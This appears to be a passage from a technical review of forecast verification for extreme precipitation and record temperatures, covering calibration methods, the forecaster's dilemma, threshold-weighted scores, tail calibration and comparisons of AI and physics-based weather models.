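An earlier study, *Improving ensemble extreme precipitation forecasts using generative artificial intelligence* (Sha, Sobash and Gagne, 2024), did measure reliability and resolution for the same event. It trained its correction on American GEFS reforecasts for 2002–2019 and tested it on operational forecasts for 2021. The reforecasts had five members and the operational ensemble had 31, so the test also showed whether the correction still worked with a larger ensemble.

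They compared their method with an analogue ensemble, which looks up past forecasts similar to today's and uses the rain that followed them. At 40 mm in six hours, the analogue forecasts were more reliable than the raw ensemble but had lower resolution, meaning they separated the risky cases less well, and their probabilities rarely exceeded 30%. The raw ensemble's probabilities were so exaggerated that its reliability curve lay close to the no-skill line.

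A shortage of past events probably explains much of the lost resolution. Rain exceeded 40 mm in roughly 0.4% of six-hour periods in the area tested. At that rate, 18 years would contain about 26 events for a given place and time of day. The analogue ensemble uses 31 past cases for each forecast, so a probability of 50% would require more than half of the recorded events to be among them. Days with very different risks can therefore get similar low probabilities.

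Sha and colleagues instead used two neural networks. The first corrected each of the 31 members, and the second, a diffusion model, started from random noise and generated two new rain forecasts from each corrected member, giving 62 in total. For rain above the local 99th percentile, the 62-member ensemble was about as reliable as the analogue forecasts and kept the resolution of the raw ensemble. High probabilities were about as common as in the raw ensemble, but heavy rain followed them more often. At 40 mm, the new ensemble had the best overall results of the three, although its resolution fell at longer lead times.

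The Brier scores at the 99th percentile show how much each step contributed:

| Brier score × 100 | 6–48 hours | 54–96 hours | 102–144 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.948 | 1.012 | 1.054 |
| Corrected members only | 0.917 | 0.981 | 1.042 |
| Corrected members plus diffusion model | 0.899 | 0.964 | 1.030 |

The diffusion model lowered the score by a further 1–2%. Doubling a perfect ensemble from 31 to 62 independent members would lower it by 1.6% by reducing counting noise alone. Sha and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the method is partly meant to produce extra members. That is reasonable for a user of the forecasts, but the fair Brier score would have shown whether the diffusion model did more than enlarge the ensemble.

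For light rain, the analogue forecasts were better. Sha and colleagues suspect that the first network made the members too similar and increased the raw ensemble's tendency to forecast drizzle too often. They calculated confidence intervals for the Brier skill scores by resampling events and non-events separately, which fixes the number of events. They do not mention keeping grid points from the same day together, so the intervals may be too narrow for a year with only a few large storms.

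### Calibrating forecasts for the next few hours

Nowcasts, which cover the next few hours, can have the same problem of exaggerated probabilities. Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025), in *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting*, studied a neural network that gives probabilities for 12 classes of rain rate, the highest being more than 10 mm an hour. They measured its calibration error across all the thresholds:

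error = (1/K) Σₖ (1/B) Σ_b |f_bk − p̄_bk|

Here K is the number of thresholds and B is the number of probability bins (20). For each threshold and bin, f is the observed frequency and p̄ is the average forecast. Every bin has the same weight because weighting by the number of forecasts would let dry cases dominate.

The best method reduced this error from 0.079 to 0.060, or by 23.5%. It used a small classifier to identify pixels where the network's most likely rain class was probably wrong, and made the probabilities less confident only at those pixels. Making the whole forecast less confident by the same factor did not help (0.080). A third method, which chose a different factor for each pixel, raised the error to 0.082 when it took lead time into account and to 0.096 when it did not.

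Kurki and colleagues conclude that the successful method did not reduce forecast quality, because the F1 score only fell from 0.565 to 0.564. This score compares hits with misses and false alarms for yes-or-no forecasts of more than 1 mm an hour. It is a weak test of resolution because if a calibration gave 60% to every "yes" pixel and 5% to every "no" pixel, F1 would stay the same, but all the differences within each group would be lost.

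This test also used a held-out sample rather than a held-out year. Kurki and colleagues developed and tested the calibration on data from a different period than the original network's training data. The final test used 47,000 image patches that were not used to fit the calibration, but they do not say whether those patches came from different days than the patches used for fitting. If not, the same storms could appear in both sets.

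### Laxmi: an AI model retrained on satellite rain

Calibration can also happen inside the weather model, by changing the rain data it learns from. Schmitt and colleagues tried this after finding much less extreme rain in the ERA5 reanalysis than in the IMERG satellite data. They kept the design of AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble, and nearly all its atmospheric data, but replaced ERA5 rain with IMERG rain. They trained the new model, Laxmi, on data from June 2000 to December 2023.

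The main test used 94 start times from February to December 2024, two on one day of each week, with 50 members per forecast. It covered daily rain between 60°S and 60°N. One day ahead, Laxmi compared with AIFS and with IFS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, as follows:

| Measure | Against AIFS | Against IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ranked probability score | 19.3% lower | 20.1% lower |
| Error of the ensemble mean | 8.7% lower | 8.9% lower |
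| Brier skill score, 95th percentile | 57.2% higher | 54.4% higher |

The 57% is the relative increase in skill score, not the reduction in error. If AIFS had a skill score of 0.20, for example, Laxmi would have 0.31, and its Brier score would be about 14% lower. Rain exceeds the 95th percentile on one day in 20, far more often than flood-causing extremes occur. Laxmi's advantage over AIFS shrinks with lead time, and its improvement in the continuous ranked probability score was 3.4% on day ten.

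Sampling error is not the main concern here, because each date includes many separate weather systems around the world and the event is fairly common. However, the two forecasts from the same day share much of their weather, so the sample is closer to 47 independent forecasts than 94.

The choice of rain data matters more. Laxmi was trained on IMERG, and Schmitt and colleagues scored it against IMERG, while AIFS was trained on ERA5. Some of the gain must come from matching IMERG's rain amounts, including their errors. According to Google DeepMind's *PARDIG*, a newer satellite-based estimate agrees better with independent radar and gauges than IMERG does, especially in extreme rain.

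Rasp and colleagues trained one of WeatherNext 3's rain outputs on IMERG and another on PARDIG. The IMERG output scored better than the PARDIG output against IMERG, but worse against American radar. The PARDIG output improved on earlier models by up to 60% against IMERG, 30% against radar and 10% against gauges. The regions and accumulation periods also differed, so the choice of reference data may not explain all of the difference between these figures.

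Schmitt and colleagues also compared Laxmi with uncalibrated forecasts. Quantile mapping from ERA5 to IMERG might have given AIFS some of the same improvement with much less computation. Laxmi's ensemble was less overconfident: its spread-to-error ratio one day ahead was 0.83, against 0.50 for AIFS and 0.66 for IFS (1 is ideal). This suggests better reliability, but without separate values for REL and RES, it is unclear how much of the 57% came from better resolution.

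Laxmi still forecast higher amounts too rarely. It forecast more than 50 mm in a day 68% as often as IMERG recorded it, compared with about 30% for the other two models. Above 100 mm, the figure was 38% for Laxmi and 17% for IFS. Above 300 mm, it was almost zero for Laxmi and about 10% for IFS. These percentages compare the overall frequency of heavy rain and do not show whether the models put it in the right place.

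### Ten Indian storms

Schmitt and colleagues tested forecasts of heavier rain in particular places, using all ten tropical systems of at least depression strength that made landfall in India between February 2024 and September 2025. The forecasts started at least three days before landfall and gave the probability that four-day rainfall would exceed each of several thresholds. For each storm and threshold, the study counted the model with the lowest Brier score as the best.

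| Threshold | Laxmi | IFS | AIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 100 mm together | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 150 mm | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 250 mm | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that IFS remains essential at very high thresholds. At 250 mm, Laxmi and IFS each won five of the ten storms, which is weak evidence either for that conclusion or for the two models being equally good. If the storms are independent and Laxmi has the same chance of winning each one, an exact 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 19% to 81%. Laxmi would win five or more of ten storms about one time in 40 if its chance were 19%, and five or fewer about as rarely if its chance were 81%.

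The apparent decline from seven wins at 150 mm to five at 250 mm is no more certain. Seven wins out of ten give an interval of 35% to 93%, which overlaps most of the interval for five wins. If the three models were equally good, each would have a 2% chance of winning at least seven storms at a threshold chosen in advance. But Schmitt and colleagues tested five thresholds, so Laxmi had several chances to reach seven wins.

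Results at different thresholds within one storm are not independent. If a model puts the storm 200 km too far north, it will probably do badly at 50, 100 and 250 mm. The 12 wins out of 20 at the two lowest thresholds come from only ten storms. Counting them as 20 independent trials gives an interval of 36% to 81%. If the same model won at both thresholds in every storm, the real sample would be six wins out of ten, with an interval of 26% to 88%.

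Counting wins also ignores their size. Laxmi had the lowest Brier score averaged over the ten storms at every threshold, including 250 mm, so its wins may have been larger than its losses. One or two storms could account for its lower average, and scoring only places where a storm struck can also mislead. The stronger evidence for IFS at the extremes is that Laxmi almost never forecasts more than 300 mm in a day.

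More storms would narrow the range only slowly. Laxmi won four of five American hurricanes at 100 mm, which gives an interval of 28% to 99% for its win rate. Schmitt and colleagues also scored 46 landfalling cyclones worldwide, enough to estimate a win rate near 50% to within about 15 percentage points. Estimating it to within 10 points would take about 96 storms. At ten storms every 20 months, collecting that many from India alone would take 16 years, and the models would change many times before then.

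## Selected extreme events and scores that emphasise them

When heavy rain is rare, verifiers often collect the worst storms of recent years and check whether the forecasts for those days warned of them, as Schmitt and colleagues did for ten Indian storms. This makes full use of the scarce events, but it discards thousands of quiet days and, with them, nearly all the false alarms.

### The forecaster's dilemma

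Suppose heavy rain falls on 10 days out of 1,000. One forecaster says 60% every day, and another always gives the base rate of 1%. Their Brier scores are:

| Forecast every day | The 10 event days | All 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.358 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0099 |

The first forecaster seems far better on the event days but scores 36 times worse over the whole period. A forecaster who always said 100% would score perfectly on the event days. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster has to choose between an honest probability and one that will look good afterwards.

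Selecting events can also mislead a verifier when every forecaster is honest. In the earlier example of 1,000 days with 50 events, relabelling the forecasts made them perfectly reliable and improved the Brier score. On the 50 event days alone, it worsened the score from 0.467 to 0.565, so a verifier who looked only at those days would wrongly reject the relabelling. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the general point that sorting forecasts by their outcomes biases the evaluation even if the forecasts are calibrated.

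Forecasts of the rain amount have the same problem. *Beyond the record* includes a short proof for an ideal mean forecast μ, the average of all the amounts that could fall given what the forecaster knows. If a verifier keeps only the cases in which the observed amount Y exceeds u, the average error is

μ − E[Y | Y > u]

which is always negative, and raising u can only make it more negative or leave it unchanged. Suppose the possible amounts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm. When more than 20 mm falls, the average amount is 30 mm, so the ideal forecast of 10 mm looks 20 mm too low. When more than 50 mm falls, it looks 50 mm too low. A model that seems to underestimate the most extreme storms by the largest amounts may therefore have no fault at all.

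Selecting cases by the forecast does not cause this bias. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, explain that the selection of a subset for checking calibration must not depend on the observations, because the forecaster did not know them when making the forecast. A verifier can therefore test reliability on all days with a high forecast probability of heavy rain, but not on all days when heavy rain fell.

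### Discrimination

Selecting cases by outcome is valid for measuring discrimination, which is whether forecasts were higher before events than before non-events. Discrimination is usually measured with the relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The verifier chooses a probability as the warning threshold, then calculates the share of events that had a warning (the hit rate) and the share of non-events that had one (the false alarm rate). Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the curve. The area under it is the chance that a random event day had a higher forecast than a random non-event day, with ties counting as half. Forecasts with no discrimination have an area of 0.5.

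In the 1,000-day example, acting only on the 60% forecasts gives a hit rate of 0.48 and a false alarm rate of 0.027. Acting on the 20% forecasts as well raises these to 0.84 and 0.166. The area under the ROC curve is 0.865.

The hit rate is calculated only from event days and the false alarm rate only from the other days. A verifier could therefore keep all 50 events and a random tenth of the 950 non-events without changing either rate on average. The same sampling would distort a reliability diagram. All 24 events that followed a 60% forecast would remain, but only two or three of the 26 non-events would, so the observed frequency would rise from 48% to about 90%. The sample still needs both kinds of day, because with event days alone the false alarm rate can't be calculated and a forecaster who always warns gets a perfect hit rate.

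The ROC curve does not change if calibration changes the probabilities but keeps their order. It can therefore show whether calibration blurred the differences between days, but not whether the new probabilities are right.

*Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) uses the Peirce skill score, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The score has no explicit dependence on the base rate, which helps when comparing thresholds. If the forecasts are calibrated, it is highest when users act on any probability above the base rate. In the example, users would then act on both upper classes and the score would be 0.67, but 158 of the 200 warnings would be false alarms. The false alarm rate is low because it divides these 158 by all 950 days without heavy rain.

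Baggio and Muzy also compared two ways of training the same neural network to forecast strong wind and heavy hourly rain in south-eastern France, one to six hours ahead. One version learned only whether the threshold was exceeded, while the other learned the full distribution of values. The second version's relative advantage grew as exceedances became rarer. This supports the idea behind Scheuerer's curve, that lighter rain contains information about the risk of heavy rain.

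### Separating heavy rain from moderate rain

Picking out heavy rain when it is already clear that a region will be wet is harder than telling heavy rain from dry weather, which can be fairly easy. Ben Bouallègue (2023), in *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events*, tested whether forecasts could do this for daily rain over Europe in summer 2021. Heavy rain was defined as an amount above the local 95th percentile, and the comparison used only cases in which the observed amount exceeded the 70th percentile. By definition, about one in six of those cases should be heavy.

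The study compared four indices calculated from the ECMWF ensemble. ECMWF's established extreme forecast index compares the whole forecast distribution with the model's climate. The shift of tails compares only the upper ends of the two distributions, and a third index measures how unusual the ensemble mean is. Ben Bouallègue's new index, the crossing-point forecast, gives the most extreme amount for which the risk is higher than usual.

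Over all cases, the four methods had similar ROC curves. Among the wetter cases, the crossing-point forecast and the shift of tails did better than the other two, especially three and six days ahead, and the extreme forecast index did worst. Including the dry cases hid this difference, which was found for only one summer.

Ben Bouallègue notes that the same selection would not be valid for proper scores such as the Brier score. To check the reliability of the crossing-point forecast, the study instead grouped cases by forecast value. The forecasts were more reliable at longer lead times, because the ensemble members were too similar in the first few days.

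### 120 heavy-rain cases on the Danube and Tisza

In a Hungarian study, *Calibrating forecasts of heavy precipitation in river catchments*, Mátrai and Ihász (2017) applied quantile mapping to ECMWF forecasts of daily rain averaged over catchments of the Danube and Tisza. They compared the model's climate with the observed climate in 20 catchments and tested the correction on 120 selected extreme events from 2008 to 2013.

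The model's climate came from reforecasts for five weeks of the year over 20 years, which gave only about 100 start dates. It was close to the observed climate for light and moderate rain in flat areas, where calibration was generally unnecessary. It differed more from the observed climate in the mountains and for heavy rain, and the differences changed from one model version to the next.

In the 120 cases, the raw ensemble mean tended to be too low, and the wettest member was too high about as often as too low. Mátrai and Ihász sorted the members from driest to wettest and counted how often the observed amount fell in each part of the range. Over all days, a reliable ensemble gives equal counts. For the selected cases, the counts became slightly more even after calibration, and Mátrai and Ihász concluded that calibration had improved forecasts of extreme rain.

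That conclusion does not follow, because even a perfect ensemble should give uneven counts for events chosen by their outcome. In the exponential example above, every case with more than 20 mm falls in the top 14% of the forecast distribution. Making every forecast wetter would even out the counts, whether or not the change was justified. Perfectly even counts for extreme events alone would suggest that the ensemble forecasts too much rain in general.

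The set does show how the correction worked in one flood. On 2 June 2013, an average of 48.2 mm fell on the catchment of the Inn, a tributary of the Danube. The model's climate there was too wet below about 22 mm and too dry above it, so calibration raised the chances of large amounts and moved the forecast slightly towards the observed value. Calibration changed nothing beyond 50 mm, just above the amount that fell, because there were too few reforecasts and observations to calculate a correction.

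Cases like these can reveal storms that the ensemble missed entirely, or a correction that moves amounts in the wrong direction. But to estimate how often the calibrated system would have forecast similar rain that never came, the researchers would also need every day on which either version had forecast heavy rain. The number of independent storms may also be well below 120. The 2013 rain lasted four days and affected three upper Danube catchments, so that one flood could account for up to 12 cases if each catchment and day counted separately.

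### Weighting thresholds instead of days

Threshold-weighted scores emphasise heavy rain but keep every day in the sample. The most widely used is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the sum of Brier scores over all thresholds:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The only new term is w(z), the weight given to threshold z. If w is 1 above 20 mm and 0 below it, only the Brier scores for thresholds above 20 mm count. Raising every forecast and observed amount below 20 mm to 20 mm and then calculating the ordinary CRPS gives the same result.

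Suppose one forecast gives equal chances to 10 and 30 mm, and another is certain of 10 mm.

| Forecast | Score if 5 mm falls | Score if 40 mm falls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 30 mm, equally likely | 2.5 mm | 12.5 mm |
| 10 mm for certain | 0 mm | 20 mm |

The first forecast scores worse when only 5 mm falls, because it gave a false alarm. If 5 mm and 40 mm are the only possible outcomes, it has the better average score only when 40 mm falls more than a quarter of the time. The score remains proper because its weights depend on thresholds fixed in advance, not on the observed rainfall.

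Weighting a score towards extremes can reveal differences between forecasts that the unweighted score does not show. Loveday and Hertneky cite an earlier temperature study in which meteorologists' forecasts and automated forecasts had similar mean squared errors. When the researchers weighted the error towards extreme thresholds, the meteorologists did better.

Weighting a score does not add events to the sample. If 10 days out of 1,000 had more than 20 mm, the weighted score still relies on those 10 days for evidence about how well the system forecasts such rain. Doubling all the weights doubles both the difference between two forecasts' scores and its standard error, so the difference is no more significant. The ordinary CRPS may even be more precise because it includes lighter rain, but it measures performance across all rain amounts. As *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation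 Models* (2026) notes, judging forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with suitable scores.

### An AI model and a high-resolution model on extreme rain

Loveday and Hertneky used the weighted score to compare forecasts of six-hour rainfall at American weather stations from GraphCast and the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR). GraphCast is an AI model with grid points 0.25° apart, and HRRR is a physics-based model with a 3 km grid. The test covered forecasts up to 48 hours ahead from January 2022 to August 2024, a period after GraphCast's training data ended.

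Each model gave only one forecast. If HRRR put a storm 10 km from where it struck, scoring point by point would penalise it twice, once for the rain it forecast in the wrong place and once for the rain it missed. A smoother model that missed the storm would be penalised only once. To reduce this effect, Loveday and Hertneky treated all the grid points around a station as an ensemble. The smaller neighbourhood, about 21 by 27 km, contained 63 HRRR points but only one GraphCast point. The larger one, about 63 by 81 km, contained 567 HRRR points and nine GraphCast points.

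With neighbourhoods of similar size, HRRR had the better ordinary CRPS at every lead time, but for thresholds above the 99th percentile it was better only at short lead times. With single grid points instead, GraphCast had the better weighted score throughout. The choice of neighbourhood therefore changed the ranking, and more so for extreme rain.

Loveday and Hertneky then estimated how well each model could discriminate after a simple correction. They adjusted the forecast amounts with a non-decreasing curve fitted to the same data and recalculated the weighted score. The correction mattered because GraphCast forecast heavy rain much too rarely, which calibration might fix. HRRR still discriminated better six hours ahead. From 24 hours onwards, GraphCast was slightly better in the larger neighbourhood, but the difference was not significant. Because the correction was fitted to the test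 data, these scores show potential skill, not what a real calibration would achieve.

There is less evidence at the 99.9th percentile, where HRRR was significantly better only six hours ahead and only in the larger neighbourhood. Each station had at most 973 forecasts per lead time, so if the percentiles were accurate, it would have about ten events above the 99th percentile and one above the 99.9th. Even with many stations, the absence of other significant differences at the higher threshold is weak evidence that the models were equally good.

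### Why average scores cannot identify a tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that average scores cannot assess properties such as the tail index, even with unlimited data. The tail index, ξ in Scheuerer's curve, describes how slowly the probability of extreme amounts falls off.

The proof uses mixtures of two distributions. F₀ has a light tail with index x₀, and F₁ has a heavier tail with index x₁. The mixture follows F₁ with probability λ and F₀ otherwise. Its tail index is x₁ for every λ above zero, because far enough into the tail, nearly all of the mixture's probability comes from F₁.

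Now suppose some score always had its best expected value when the forecaster reported the true index. Let D(λ) be the expected score for reporting x₀ minus the expected score for reporting x₁, with low scores being good. Expected scores average over the two parts of the mixture, so

D(λ) = λ D(1) + (1 − λ) D(0)

The true index is x₁ under F₁, so D(1) is positive. It is x₀ under F₀, so D(0) is negative. D is a straight line in λ, so it is still negative when λ is just above zero. But the true index is x₁ for every λ above zero, so D should be positive for all of them. Therefore, no such score exists. For example, if D(1) is 1 and D(0) is −1, a mixture with a 1% heavy part gives D = −0.98, and the score strongly favours the wrong index.

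The variance of a distribution also has no such score, but a forecaster can calculate it from two averages that do. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that a forecaster cannot calculate non-constant tail properties of this kind from any finite number of well-behaved quantities that have such scores.

Asking forecasters for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem either, because a forecast with a completely wrong tail can have an expected score as close to the best possible as we like. Suppose the true chance of more than 50 mm is 0.0045%, and a forecaster adds a small heavy-tailed part that raises it to 0.0145%. The forecast probability is now more than three times the true one, but the expected Brier score worsens by only 0.00000001. By a rough calculation, this difference would take about 200 years of independent days to reach two standard errors. Allen and colleagues proved that using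 several scores together does not remove this limit, which also applies to threshold-weighted scores.

The theorem is about the tail beyond every threshold. For a fixed amount such as 50 mm, the true probability still has the best expected Brier score, so the obstacle is having too few events.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues therefore proposed testing the reliability of the tail directly, with a property they call tail calibration. A forecast has it if it passes the two checks from their European rain test. The check on occurrence compares the observed frequency of rain above a high threshold t with the average forecast probability:

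P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)]

This ratio should approach 1 as t rises. The check on severity calculates, for each case above t,

Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

and these values should become evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the forecast gives a 2% chance of more than 50 mm and a 1% chance of more than 60 mm, and 60 mm falls, Z is 0.5. The amount was in the middle of the forecast's range above 50 mm.

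A forecast can pass the severity check and fail the occurrence check, or the reverse. If its probabilities are ten times too high at every threshold above 50 mm, its severity values are still perfect but its occurrence ratio is wrong. In an example by Allen and colleagues, the forecaster issues the right mix of mild and extreme forecasts but assigns them to days at random. The occurrence ratio is right because the average forecast probability matches the observed frequency at every threshold. The severity check fails because the largest amounts mostly follow forecasts that gave them almost no chance.

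Errors can also cancel in both checks. Another forecaster gives exceedance probabilities that are 50% too high on half the days and 50% too low on the other half. This forecaster passes both checks when the verifier pools all the cases, but not when they examine each kind of forecast separately.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

Several studies from late 2026 apply these methods to events that broke local records. None of them is about rain. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that temperature varies smoothly, which provides large samples, and that too few events might limit the same kind of study for extreme rain. Even for temperature and wind, the counts fall quickly once the old record is passed. *Beyond the record* counted the cases over land in 2022, with two times a day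 on a 1.5° grid:

| Margin beyond the old record | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 5,129 | 1,665 | 2,971 |
| More than 0.5 standard deviations | 1,772 | 764 | 1,437 |
| More than 1 | 610 | 446 | 688 |
| More than 2 | 28 | 203 | 200 |
| More than 3 | 0 | 114 | 59 |

The full sample has about 4.8 million cases, but only 28 of them broke a heat record by more than two standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year.

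At that margin, two days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had a 61% better threshold-weighted score than ECMWF's IFS ensemble. On the 28 record cases alone, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse. Much of its advantage came from days without such a record, because IFS forecast these events about eight times as often as they occurred. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but the 61% is not evidence that WeatherNext 2 forecast the record heat better.

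Which events counted as records also depended on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues compared the ERA5 reanalysis with the data that ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts start from, using the same ERA5 thresholds for both. ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the other data set had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. These shared cases made up 51% of the ERA5 records, compared with 65% for the much more common events above the 90th percentile.

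The choice of reference data affected the rankings. Two AI ensembles clearly beat IFS on records when ECMWF's operational data was the reference, but with ERA5 they had worse Brier scores than IFS for forecasts three days ahead. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the AI models, which is useful evidence because neither model was trained directly on those measurements.

The same study gives a practical example of the forecaster's dilemma. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were above every IFS member. After statistical correction, the share fell to 9–16%, about as low as for the AI models. But the corrected forecasts predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred, and their Brier score for records was still worse than those of the AI models. A comparison based only on the records would not have shown this.

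### What correction did to record probabilities

The same correction can improve discrimination and still damage reliability in the tail. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, corrected forecasts of daily maximum temperature by fitting a bell curve to data from the preceding 60 days. The fitting minimised the CRPS. These are the results for one to seven days ahead, with ERA5 as the reference:

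| Forecast | CRPS | Forecast records ÷ observed records | Brier score for records × 10,000 | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | 1.023 K | 1.09 | 28.2 | 0.980 |
| IFS, corrected | 0.815 K | 2.81 | 30.0 | 0.989 |
| WeatherNext 2, raw | 0.964 K | 0.37 | 25.0 | 0.986 |
| WeatherNext 2, corrected | 0.687 K | 1.97 | 23.8 | 0.992 |

Correction greatly improved the temperature forecasts overall and slightly improved the ranking of record and non-record days. But it made the IFS predict records almost three times too often, which worsened its Brier score for records. WeatherNext 2 went from predicting too few records to predicting too many. Ordinary temperatures dominate the CRPS, as lighter rain does for rainfall forecasts, so errors in the chance of a record had little effect on the fitting.

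Wang and colleagues fixed most of this problem with a simple relabelling. They replaced each of WeatherNext 2's corrected record probabilities with the frequency of records that had followed similar probabilities in the previous 60 days, pooled over all land areas. The ratio fell from 1.97 to 0.97 and the Brier score from 23.8 to 21.0. Theory predicts this improvement when forecasts separate the days well but give them the wrong probabilities. The method also needed enough past records to estimate the new probabilities, which a global temperature data set can provide.

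Wang and colleagues also tested a neural network that corrected forecasts from another AI model, Pangu-Weather, and gave extra weight to high temperatures during training. Seven days ahead, miscalibration made up 1% of its Brier score for records, against 12% for the corrected WeatherNext 2 forecasts. After recalibration of both sets of forecasts on the test data with the CORP method, WeatherNext 2 had the better score, 23.9 against 25.5, because its resolution was better. Before recalibration, the neural network had the better score because its better reliability outweighed its poorer resolution.

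The errors were larger at higher thresholds, where there were fewer cases. The corrected WeatherNext 2 forecasts predicted temperatures at least half a standard deviation above the record 3.2 times too often, and those at least a full standard deviation above it 6.7 times too often. The last figure has a 95% interval of 4.0 to 14.9 and is based on 654 cases out of 13.7 million. Because each day is counted once for each of the seven lead times, those 654 cases represent only about 93 different combinations of place and date.
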